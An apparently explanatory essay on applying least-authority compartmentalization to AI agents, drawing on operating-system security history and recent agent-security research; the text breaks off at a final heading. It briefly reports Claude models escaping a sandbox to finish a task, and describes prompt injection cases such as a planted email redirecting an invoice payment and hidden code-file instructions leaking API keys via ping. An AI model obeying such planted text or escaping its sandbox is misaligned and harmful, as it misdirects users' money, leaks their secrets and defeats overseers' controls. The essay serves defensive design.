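# Least-authority compartmentalization inside AI agents

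## What an agent is made of and what least authority means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, the model turns text into more text. When the software connects it to a mailbox, a bank account and somewhere to run code, and feeds each result back to it in a loop, the model can work through a job of many steps without human input between them. The quickest way to build such a system is to let every part of it use all the authority the user gave the whole. In least-authority compartmentalization, the builder instead divides the agent into modules, each with its own job, and gives each module only the authority and information its current job needs. Operating-system researchers worked out this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

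### One request, step by step

Suppose a person asks an assistant to pay a £340 invoice that arrived by email. The invoice is genuine, and the supplier's bank details are in an attached PDF. But the mailbox also holds a message from an attacker, who writes that the supplier has changed banks and that the £340 must go to a new account, which belongs to the attacker.

The assistant consists of a model and a *harness*, the ordinary software around the model (sometimes called the scaffold). The harness first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and any useful notes from *memory*, the store that persists between sessions. The model reads this and produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a mailbox search for "invoice". In this role the model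 is the *planner*, the module that decides which steps to take. A *tool* is ordinary code, and the search happens only when the harness runs that code with the user's mail credentials.

The harness adds the search results to the context and calls the model again. The next tool call might extract the text of the PDF, which the harness does in the *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code and edit files. The model then makes a tool call to pay £340 to an account number, and finally writes a short reply to the user.

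The harness records each model call, tool call and result in a *session log*, an append-only record. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a commercial product that puts the session, harness and sandbox behind separate interfaces. Its log is stored outside the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once, so the original messages remain in the log if the harness replaces older ones with a model-written summary when the window fills up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had at first put everything in one container. Code that Claude wrote then ran next to the agent's credentials, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting Claude to read its own environment.

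Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that "harness" has no settled definition. They divide it into eight components and insist on separating the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the rules on which actions need the user's approval. The two fail independently. In the invoice example, the agent can pay the wrong account even when the sandbox works perfectly.

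### Planted instructions and other causes of harm

When the model picks an account to pay, the user's request and both emails are in its context as one run of text, and the stranger's attack depends on this. *Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept, demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, and raised the concern that email assistants might read a hostile message and then send out private data.

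Training a language model to tell instructions from data makes prompt injection attacks rarer, as does filtering, but David C doubts that anyone will prevent them completely in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can take a query in a form that keeps the user's input from ever running as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

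*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often these attacks work in simulated office, Slack, travel booking and banking applications. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals. One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which is nearly the same as the invoice case. Sixteen banking tasks and nine goals make 144 pairs. The first version had 629 pairs in all, and version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used, has 949, with all the growth in the office suite. Ordinary code scores the results by inspecting the simulated bank or mailbox afterwards, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

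AgentDojo yields three scores. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal comes about. Descriptions of the third score, *utility under attack*, differ. Debenedetti and colleagues count a pair only if the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* describes the score as success on the user's task under injection and notes that the scores can overlap. An agent that pays both the supplier and the thief would fail under the first description but pass under the second, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

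A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is also weak evidence that a defense works if the defense has faced only the stock attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined five benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found that all of them rely on template attacks not tailored to the task. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, had warned about this and intended it as a framework to which others would add attacks designed against each new defense.

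The benchmark covers only one cause of harm. A model can also make a mistake, such as reading £340 as £3,400 or paying the same invoice twice. Or it can pursue aims its developers never intended and misdirect money with no outsider involved. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists similar causes: misaligned instructions, adversarial inputs, and errors that compound over many steps.

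In practice, error and wrong ends are hard to tell apart. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Nobody had attacked the models, and in a sense they were doing their job. Anthropic also observed in the same post that weaker models make more obvious mistakes while stronger ones are better at finding ways around restrictions, so better models don't simply make the problem smaller.

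Least authority is attractive mainly because a limit on what a module can do applies whatever made the module go wrong. A filter on incoming email, by contrast, doesn't protect against a misread figure or a model with bad aims.

### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of its eight design principles matter most here. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder distrust shortcuts that reuse the result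 of an old check, because the authority may have changed since.

Neither principle specifies how a system should record who may do what. One method is the access list, in which each resource keeps a list of the accounts that may use it. The other is the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object it names. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two methods are not equivalent, though they can look like one table read by column or by row. Under access lists, a program refers to a resource by a name, such as a file name, and the system then looks up whether the program's account is on the list, so the name and the power to use the resource come from different places. A capability identifies the resource and also grants the power to use it.

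Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for power that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a program opens a file on Unix, for example, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of what goes wrong. About eleven years earlier, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler was kept in a directory named SYSX and recorded usage statistics in a file there, (SYSX)STAT. To let it write this file, the staff gave the compiler a license to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named (SYSX)BILL, which held the company's billing information. The compiler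 passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject any file name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to use that directory. It could reject only (SYSX)BILL, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. The code had been correct until someone granted the license. Tymshare then added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon encountered applications that needed more than two.

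In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its license, and could not keep them apart. Such a program is called a *confused deputy* because someone who lacks its legitimate authority can lead it to use that authority for them. With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a capability to the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. A user without a capability to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

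Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, find the same structure in coding agents, where the harness has the user's privileges and the model chooses the names those privileges act on. In the invoice example, the account number corresponds to (SYSX)BILL. As a remedy, they define a capability as a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is a type of effect and *φ* is a test on the arguments. The harness runs a tool call only if the agent holds a capability whose *e* matches the tool's effect and whose *φ* is true of the arguments. For the invoice, *e* would be "make a payment", and *φ* would be true only of the supplier's account and the sum of £340. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the pure form of the idea, because the model still refers to things by name and the harness looks them up in a table the model can't alter.

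The analogy is imperfect. The compiler's code already distinguished statistics from debugging output and lacked only a way to pass that distinction to the operating system, but a model has no fixed code that makes such distinctions. If a model has one capability to pay the supplier and another to pay anybody, a well-written email may steer it to the wrong one. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A designer should therefore worry first about which capabilities a model holds, since nobody can guarantee how it will choose among them.

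### Permission is not authority

Suppose the builder splits the assistant into one module that only reads email and returns an account number, and another that makes the payment. The reading module has no access to the bank, but if the paying module sends money to whatever account number it gets, whoever controls the reading module controls where the money goes.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission from authority. *Permission* covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while *authority* covers every effect it can cause, including effects that pass through other programs. In their example, Alice may read the Unix password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. They remark that it's unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to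 minimize. For an agent it should be authority, because the email reader would look safe if we checked only each module's permissions.

Authority is harder to calculate because it depends on how the programs in between behave. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound it. The first considers only the connections between programs and assumes that every program does the worst those connections allow, which is safe but pessimistic. The second also considers what some of the programs actually do, so it gives a tighter bound. In an agent, it makes sense to use the pessimistic bound for any module that contains a model, and the tighter one only where ordinary, inspectable code is in the path. For example, a few lines of code that compare the returned account number with a list of known payees greatly reduce the reading module's authority without changing its permissions.

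The minimum authority a program needs also depends on how it receives its inputs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first, so `cat` needs access only to those two. Like `cp`, a payment tool that accepts any account number as a string needs enough authority to cover every account it might be given.

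### Why the old principles are hard to apply

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when engineers apply these principles to agents. Least privilege requires someone to know what the job needs. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's job isn't defined until the user types it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The right policy allows the agent to open that one issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by then untrusted text is already in the context.

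Complete mediation requires checking actions at a level where rules can describe what they do. An agent that operates a browser emits clicks and keystrokes, which are too low-level for a sensible rule about payments. The checker must also be reliable. If it is a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows.

David C relays a simpler rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule prevents the stranger's email from moving any money. But it also prevents the agent from paying the invoice, because the correct account number is in the supplier's email, not the user's request, and the supplier is an outsider too.

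## How dividing software into compartments has worked and failed

Like AI agents, mail servers and web browsers have to act on data from outsiders. Since the 1990s, some engineers have divided these servers and browsers into compartments so that one bad message or web page can't take over the whole program. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 211 research projects and 61 deployed programs to see how well this works and why it is still uncommon.

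By their definition, a compartmentalization is a policy that separates a program into two or more compartments, and the enforcement of that policy while the program runs. Everything that runs in a compartment has the same permissions. A *sandbox* takes privileges away from an untrusted part, such as the code that parses requests in a web server, to protect the rest of the program. A *safebox* takes privileges away from the rest to protect one trusted part, such as the code that holds cryptographic keys. Under *mutual distrust*, neither side has any power over the other. In the invoice example, the email reader belongs in a sandbox and the bank credentials in a safebox.

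A designer can divide a program by code or by data. If an image library is the suspect part, the designer might divide by code and put the library in its own compartment. Dividing by data might mean giving each visitor to a website a separate copy of the code so that visitors can't affect one another.

OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, has to parse messages from anyone on the internet before verifying their identity. It gives this job to a separate unprivileged process, which communicates with the privileged part through a small protocol whose messages OpenSSH checks. In their survey, Lefeuvre and colleagues report that this sandbox confined real flaws that would otherwise have let attackers run code. They also report similar successes for the worker processes of the web server Nginx and the separation of websites in browsers. But researchers have also found ways to escape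 compartments in OpenSSH, Nginx, Firefox and Chrome through their interfaces. Lefeuvre and colleagues predict that if compartments become common, interface flaws will be "the main vulnerabilities of tomorrow".

### Why most programs are still undivided

In a survey of 1,520 applications from the archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, fewer than 56 had compartments. Academics or security professionals wrote most of the kinds of compartmentalized program in the survey.

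Speed used to be a strong objection to compartments. Windows NT 3.x kept its graphics code in a separate compartment, but Microsoft reversed this in version 4.0 because it slowed the system. The slowdown can be small today. *Why change the kernel ...?* (Heiser, 2025) gives a rough estimate for seL4, a *microkernel*, which is an operating-system core so small that drivers and file systems run outside it as separate components. A busy system makes about 61,000 system calls a second. If each call needs two round trips between compartments, and each trip takes 1,000 processor cycles, the trips use 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3 GHz core.

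Writing the policy is a harder problem. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that people had drawn the boundaries entirely by hand in every deployed program but one. The exception is Firefox's sandboxing of libraries, which grew out of a research project. Because drawing boundaries by hand takes a lot of work, nearly all the programs have only two or three compartments.

Tools can write policies automatically, but the policies permit too much or too little. A tool that analyzes source code permits everything the code might need, so compartments get too much privilege. A tool that records what the program does as it runs permits only that behavior, so the program may break when a user does something new. Neither kind of tool accounts for what the data means, so the survey concludes that more automation brings weaker protection against confused deputies and leaks.

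According to the survey, researchers are also partly to blame. They tend to work on policies, programming tools and enforcement separately, and the results often don't fit together. Many assume that interfaces, kernels and hardware have no flaws. They also neglect some things practitioners want, such as keeping a program running when one compartment crashes. All the automatic policy tools in the survey divide programs by code, even though dividing by data is popular in practice.

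### Bernstein's case against least privilege

Daniel J. Bernstein started writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the most popular mail server at the time. He split qmail into separate processes under several Unix accounts, and in 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. Ten years later he had paid nobody. Still, in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and wrote that minimizing privilege hadn't helped qmail at all.

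His argument depends on calling code *untrusted* only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, no matter how badly it behaves. All other code is *trusted*, even if nobody meant to trust it, because a bug in it can do harm. Removing a privilege from a program reduces the ways it can do harm, but the program becomes untrusted only when it can no longer violate any of those requirements.

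Bernstein's main example is the "DNS helper" in Netscape, an early web browser. The helper looked up the numerical address for a name such as a bank's. Researchers correctly applied least privilege by blocking its access to the local disk, which it didn't need. But an attacker could still use a bug in a DNS lookup library to take over the helper, falsify the addresses it returned from then on, and steal the user's web connections. The confinement protected the disk but couldn't prevent this attack, because the helper's job was to tell the browser where to connect. Fixing bugs in the helper was therefore as urgent after the confinement as before.

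Bernstein then applied the argument to his own mail server, qmail. Its qmail-remote program sends outgoing mail under an account named qmailr. The qmail documentation had reassured administrators that an intruder who controlled this account and others like it still couldn't take over the system. In 2007 Bernstein pointed out that the intruder could steal and alter all the outgoing mail, which is a disaster for a mail server. He admitted that he had put none of qmail's code in an untrusted prison, and attributed its security record to its small number of bugs.

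An example from Sendmail shows most clearly what he wanted instead. In 2003 Mark Dowd discovered a bug in the code that extracts an email address from a message header, and an attacker could use it to take complete control of the server. Suppose that an interpreter runs the same code but lets it read only that one message and print only one string. An attacker who takes over the code can choose the string, but they could already choose the address because they wrote the message, so the bug gives them no additional power.

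Bernstein explains how to do the same with standard Unix tools for a program that decodes JPEG images. The administrator starts it in an empty directory under its own user ID, sets its limits on new files and new processes to zero, and caps its memory. The program can then only read the image and write a bitmap.

Confining a program only works if all its data comes from a single source. If a program handles ten messages, one malicious message can corrupt the other nine, however tightly the operating system confines the program. Bernstein advises processing the data from each source separately and merging the results as late as possible.

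By this standard, a module that reads the whole mailbox and returns the supplier's account number is like the DNS helper, because the stranger's email can change the number it returns. A module that reads only the supplier's PDF is more like the address extractor, because the supplier, though an outsider, is entitled to choose the account it is paid into. A separate check must still confirm that the PDF came from the supplier.

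### What least privilege still achieves

Bernstein is right about the DNS helper, but he goes too far in dismissing least privilege, as the later history of qmail helps show. In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported integer overflows in qmail. Bernstein denied that they were a problem, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the process that receives mail. *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (Qualys, 2020) describes how the security company exploited one of them over the network in a default Debian installation. The installation limited the memory of the receiving process but not that of qmail-local, which delivers mail to users. A header line of nearly 4 GB made a 32-bit size calculation wrap around, so qmail-local copied the line into a buffer of only about 512 MB.

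The attacker could then run commands as any user except root (the administrator account, which controls the whole machine) and a few system users. Root was out of reach because qmail-local runs with the recipient's privileges and uses a substitute account for root's mail. By Bernstein's standard this is still a serious breach, since attackers could read and change users' files. But the Sendmail bug of 2003 gave attackers control of the entire machine, and qmail avoided that because of least privilege. Bernstein had long recommended a memory limit on every qmail service, and a follow-up message, Qualys' *Re* (2020), relays his view that the fault was in the operating system's startup scripts.

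People other than the designer may also change a program's code, as they have with qmail since Bernstein released his last version in 1998. Calif's *We Asked Claude to Audit Sagredo's qmail. It found a RCE* describes how the company used Claude to audit a popular modified version, which was fixed in April 2026. In 101 minutes, Claude found a remotely exploitable flaw and wrote a working exploit. A patch to qmail-remote had inserted the receiving mail server's name into a shell command, and an attacker who owns a domain can hide a command in that name. Because the flaw is in qmail-remote, the command runs as qmailr, which is the case Bernstein had imagined. Outgoing mail is exposed, as he said it would be, but the attacker needs another flaw to become root.

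Some evidence also contradicts his claim that minimizing privilege "almost never fixes the holes". *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) examined whether critical Linux flaws would have survived in a system built on a microkernel. A summary on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), gives the counts. Of 112 flaws with enough information to analyze, 33 (29%) would have been eliminated just by splitting the system into separate components. A mathematically verified kernel would have raised the share to 40%, and almost all the other flaws would have dropped below critical severity. These are judgments about designs, not results of attacks on a running system, and Heiser is a developer of seL4, so the numbers may overstate the benefit.

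The study assumed an application that needs a network, storage and a console. If the USB driver is in a separate component, a flaw in it can't hurt such an application, so the driver has become untrusted code in Bernstein's sense. His prison for the JPEG decoder also consists only of removed privileges. I think he objects to removing the privileges that are easy to remove and leaving the one that matters. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, combines the two ideas: division shrinks the attack surface without eliminating it, and the kernel that everything still has to trust is small enough to prove correct.

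Bernstein preferred to reduce bugs through careful programming, as he did in qmail. That remedy is mostly unavailable for agents, because nobody knows how to use it to stop a language model from confusing data with instructions. A designer can try to make the module containing the model untrusted and, where that fails, limit the damage.

### Isolated in memory, misled by values

In a program without compartments, functions rarely check the values they receive from each other. If an engineer later puts a boundary between two functions, an attacker who controls one side can use any unchecked value to attack the other. For *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) built ConfFuzz, a tool to measure how common these vulnerabilities are.

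ConfFuzz is a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds altered data to other software until something breaks. It takes an undivided application and treats one component as if an attacker had taken it over. Each time data crosses the interface between that component and the rest, ConfFuzz may alter function arguments, return values or shared data, for example by making a pointer refer to the wrong place or a length far too large. It can attack outwards from a sandbox or into a safebox. A memory-error detector monitors for crashes. ConfFuzz then removes duplicates, discards cases in which the hostile component only damaged itself, and looks for the smallest set of changes that reproduces each remaining crash.

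The sample contained 25 applications and 36 interfaces, combined into 39 scenarios. Sixteen of the scenarios were uses that designers of compartmentalization frameworks had proposed. ConfFuzz extracted 629 distinct potential vulnerabilities from 15,371 crashes, 379 in sandbox scenarios and 250 in safebox scenarios. Only three scenarios had none. More than three quarters of the scenarios had at least one flaw that let the attacker cause an illegal write in the other compartment. Every safebox scenario had a flaw that let the attacker read from an arbitrary address, which defeats the purpose of a safebox.

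The count of 629 doesn't measure how many holes divided programs have in practice. The applications had not been adapted for division, and a careful engineer would add checks, but the fuzzer exercised only part of many interfaces and didn't look for every type of flaw. It also found a decade-old flaw between Nginx's master and worker processes, which developers had separated deliberately, though it was hard to exploit.

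Isolation can fail without anyone breaking through it. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can run the risky library libghostscript in a sandbox. The library sends text messages back by calling a function in ImageMagick with the text, its length and the place to put it. The function copies the text there without checking. The library can't write to ImageMagick's memory directly, but it can use this function to write anything there.

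The other case concerns OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic. Some designs keep its secret keys in a safebox together with the encryption function. A caller tells the function where to find the data and the key, and where to write the output. An attacker can give the secret key's location as the data and a known value as the key. The function then encrypts the secret key and writes out the result, which the attacker can decrypt with the known value. The attack works without any outside code reading the protected memory. To prevent it, the safebox has to keep its own record of which locations hold valid keys and refuse to treat them as data.

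Corrupted data can also spread beyond the component that first receives it. In about a third of the sandbox scenarios, the hostile component crashed more than one other component. The download tool curl, for example, took corrupted data from a sandboxed library and passed it to the encryption library, which had no direct contact with the sandbox. The study therefore recommends copying and checking data as soon as it crosses a boundary, though it notes that the first recipient may not know enough about the data to check it.

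The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of flaws. ConfFuzz found 71 flaws in the Apache web server's interface for add-on modules, which has a single entry point, because Apache gives each module a structure with over 75 fields describing Apache's internal state. Isolating a text-formatting library inside the module, instead of the whole module, reduced the number of flaws by a factor of 5.5. In the interfaces without any flaws, data only went into the isolated component. For instance, the login tool `su` sends records to a logging library and gets nothing back that could make it misbehave.

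### Five ways for a divided agent to fail

These cases suggest five failure modes to look for in an agent:

- A compartment may still hold what matters, like Netscape's DNS helper, or like an email reader that has no access to the bank but supplies the account number for every payment.

- An interface may trust its input, as ImageMagick did. A payment tool might check that an account number has the right format and then pay it. The thief's account number passes because it is a perfectly good account number. A trusted module that summarizes the invoice can pass the same number along and make it look more respectable.

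- A module may become a confused deputy, as OpenSSL's encryption function did with the key. An agent's mail tool holds the user's credentials. If planted text persuades the planner to forward last month's payslips, the tool sends them with the user's authority and for the attacker's benefit.

- A grant may be too broad, or may outlast the job. An agent might get the whole mailbox to find one invoice, or keep the power to pay after the supplier has its money. Loosening a policy midway is risky too: Lefeuvre and colleagues warn in the 2024 survey that damage done under a strict policy can spread once a looser one takes effect. A planted instruction could sit harmlessly in an agent's memory until the user connects a bank account.

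- The policy may be too laborious to write. Engineers can keep the two or three boundaries of a login server for years, but an agent's job changes with every request. A developer who can't specify permissions for each one may grant everything in advance, or ask the user to approve so many steps that the user stops reading them.

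## Deciding which module holds which authority and information

By default, an agent can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker controls it, according to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025). To divide the agent into modules, a developer lists every effect it can cause and every secret it can read, and marks the modules that see untrusted content. The developer then traces what each module can cause through the modules that act on its output, and removes every permission that a module doesn't need for its job.

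### Effects, secrets and untrusted content

The list has to cover everything a tool can do, which may go beyond its intended purpose. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that exploited this, in which instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secrets such as API keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the secrets to a server the attacker controlled. `ping` therefore belongs next to the email tool on the developer's list, as a way to send text to a stranger.

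Credentials often allow far more than the job they were issued for requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. In the paper's example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

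The entry "can send email" is also too vague. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to limit an agent: which tools it sees, whether the current step needs the call, which arguments are allowed, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits. From a more specific entry, such as "can send any attachment to any address", the developer can see what could be cut.

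Parkinson and colleagues treat tool descriptions, like emails and web pages, as potentially hostile, since the model reads those too. A module that reads only another model's summary of an email also needs a mark, because the summary may repeat the attacker's instructions.

### Following authority through handoffs

For each marked module, the developer assumes that an attacker writes its output and asks what the next module would do with it. The answer depends heavily on the form of the handoff. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports anyone can write. A separate model with no tools reads each report and answers one question about it. Ordinary code reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only that word reaches the agent that acts. A hostile report can still produce a wrong "no", which may leave a real bug unfixed,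 but it can't pass instructions to the agent.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, automate the tracing for agents with many tools. They draw an arrow from one tool to another if the first returns a type of data that the second requires, or if text from the first tool's output often turned up in the second tool's input during trial runs. They then measure the *blast radius*, the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach by following arrows from the tool they first compromise:

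blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the entry tool ÷ all high-risk tools

The blast radius assumes that the attacker chooses the worst entry point. It was 100% with every tool available and 15.9% after PRISM gave each class of task its own set of tools, which cut the number of tools per set by 78.3%. These figures are averages over three benchmarks with 160 tools and 325 tasks. The agents used models from 2024 and completed 78.2% of the tasks. The measure is crude because a tool that posts a comment can count as much as one that transfers money. Matching repeated text can also miss influence when a language model paraphrases, as it usually does.

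### Removing what the job does not need

PRISM tests whether a task needs a tool by removing the tool, resetting the environment and running the task again. It defines a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, keeping the other tools the same. This is better than counting calls, since an agent may use a tool often without needing it. But the result depends on which other tools are available. If two tools do the same job, each looks unnecessary when removed alone, even though removing both breaks the task.

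Testing tools one at a time is therefore not enough, and a developer can't test every combination because 40 tools have about a trillion subsets. Luo and colleagues ran 512 trials per benchmark and trained a small model to predict the rest. The model was right about which tools were necessary 88.7% of the time, which is accurate enough to suggest cuts for a person to review but probably not to make them unsupervised.

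Each module's access to information should also be limited. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long-lived agent that keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the data the task requires and shuts down when the task ends. An attacker who takes over the temporary agent with a planted instruction can steal only what that agent was given, and loses control of it when it shuts down.

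### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A rule of thumb can catch many of the worst designs without the time a full inventory takes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that get the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. A single GitHub connector provided all three abilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change). Willison calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless", since loading an image or showing the user a link to click is enough.

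Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and it changes state or communicates externally (C). An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The rule takes its form from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*. Under that rule, programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

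Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove the assistant's exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it read only mail from trusted senders. Removing its access to sensitive data (B) means running it in an environment that contains none, which is fine for a test but useless for real mail. The developer can restrict its outgoing messages (C) by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

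The trifecta is too lax for the invoice case because it covers only data theft, and the thief can get a payment without learning any secrets. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's addition of "change state" for this reason, but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much. Meta then relabeled the overlaps "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the invoice assistant has all three properties, since a bank account is a sensitive system. The rule therefore depends on developers correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

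The rule also doesn't address harm without an attacker. An agent with B and C that never reads a stranger's text can still mistakenly pay £3,400 instead of £340. Meta acknowledges this and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

An agent as a whole can have the dangerous combination even when each of its modules passes the test. This happens if one module reads strangers' mail, another reads private files, a third sends messages, and they exchange free text. The developer therefore has to apply the rule to the authority that flows through handoffs as well as to each module's permissions.

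The rule can also be too strict. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, bans any agent from having both database access and the ability to make web requests, but notes that companies often send database results to their own internal web services. The ban would break those jobs unless it distinguished internal addresses from public ones.

How to treat an agent that changes configuration midway is less clear. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then read internal systems, provided it first permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues would refuse this switch because they make all three properties "sticky", so a session that has ever had an external channel keeps that mark after the channel closes. Stickiness makes sense for untrusted text and secrets, which remain in the model's context, but less sense for a channel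 that no longer exists. Meta's version therefore seems better here, as long as the agent left nothing running that can still send data.

### Why nobody knows the right grants in advance

An agent's job is unknown until the user types it, so someone has to decide at that moment what authority to grant. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the only person present then is the user, who may have no security expertise. OpenAI's documentation tells users to enable only the connectors the current task needs, which leaves them to apply least authority by hand. Asking users to approve each extension of the agent's authority doesn't work well either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent.

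Noyan's work suggests that a fixed grant gives most requests more permissions than they need, and that people are bad at predicting which permissions will be needed. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees of a fictional company might make, and another pass labeled each with the permissions it needed, from a list of 15. A typical request needed two to four. Noyan had also set a ceiling for each department based on the company's written policy, and in 46 cases a plausible request needed a permission the ceiling forbade. Engineers, for example, had no permission to read email, though they routinely received it from outside. Revising the policy and the ceilings reduced these cases to 3. The requests are synthetic and only one person checked a sample of the labels, but the mistakes in the ceilings look like ones a real company would make.

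Noyan proposes to grant a permission only if the department's ceiling includes it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and granting it would not create a banned combination of permissions. The design has not been tested against attacks, and it has trouble with tasks that turn out to need more permissions as they proceed. An agent investigating an outage may seem to need only the ticket system. After reading the ticket, it finds that it needs the source code, and then a place to run it. A classifier that saw only the opening request will either block the agent at this point or have granted too much at the start.

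Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's authority expand and contract during a job. The agent starts with a small baseline and can get more for a limited time, up to a limit set by its owner. Each temporary grant uses up part of a budget, and the deduction grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of the three dangerous properties the session already has, the deduction is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The agent can't get the third, however much budget remains. The proposal comes without experiments, but a separate component issues the credentials, so the limits would hold even if the planner ignored the deductions.

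There is some evidence about how planners treat such information. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have sufficed. Six agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested instructing agents to retry at the same privilege level before escalating, and training them to treat escalation as a last resort. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), an instruction helps only a little after repeated failures. Labels showing each tool's privilege reduced premature escalation, especially when combined with an instruction, though an agent may still ignore a label after a failure.

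### Hiding the tools a task does not need

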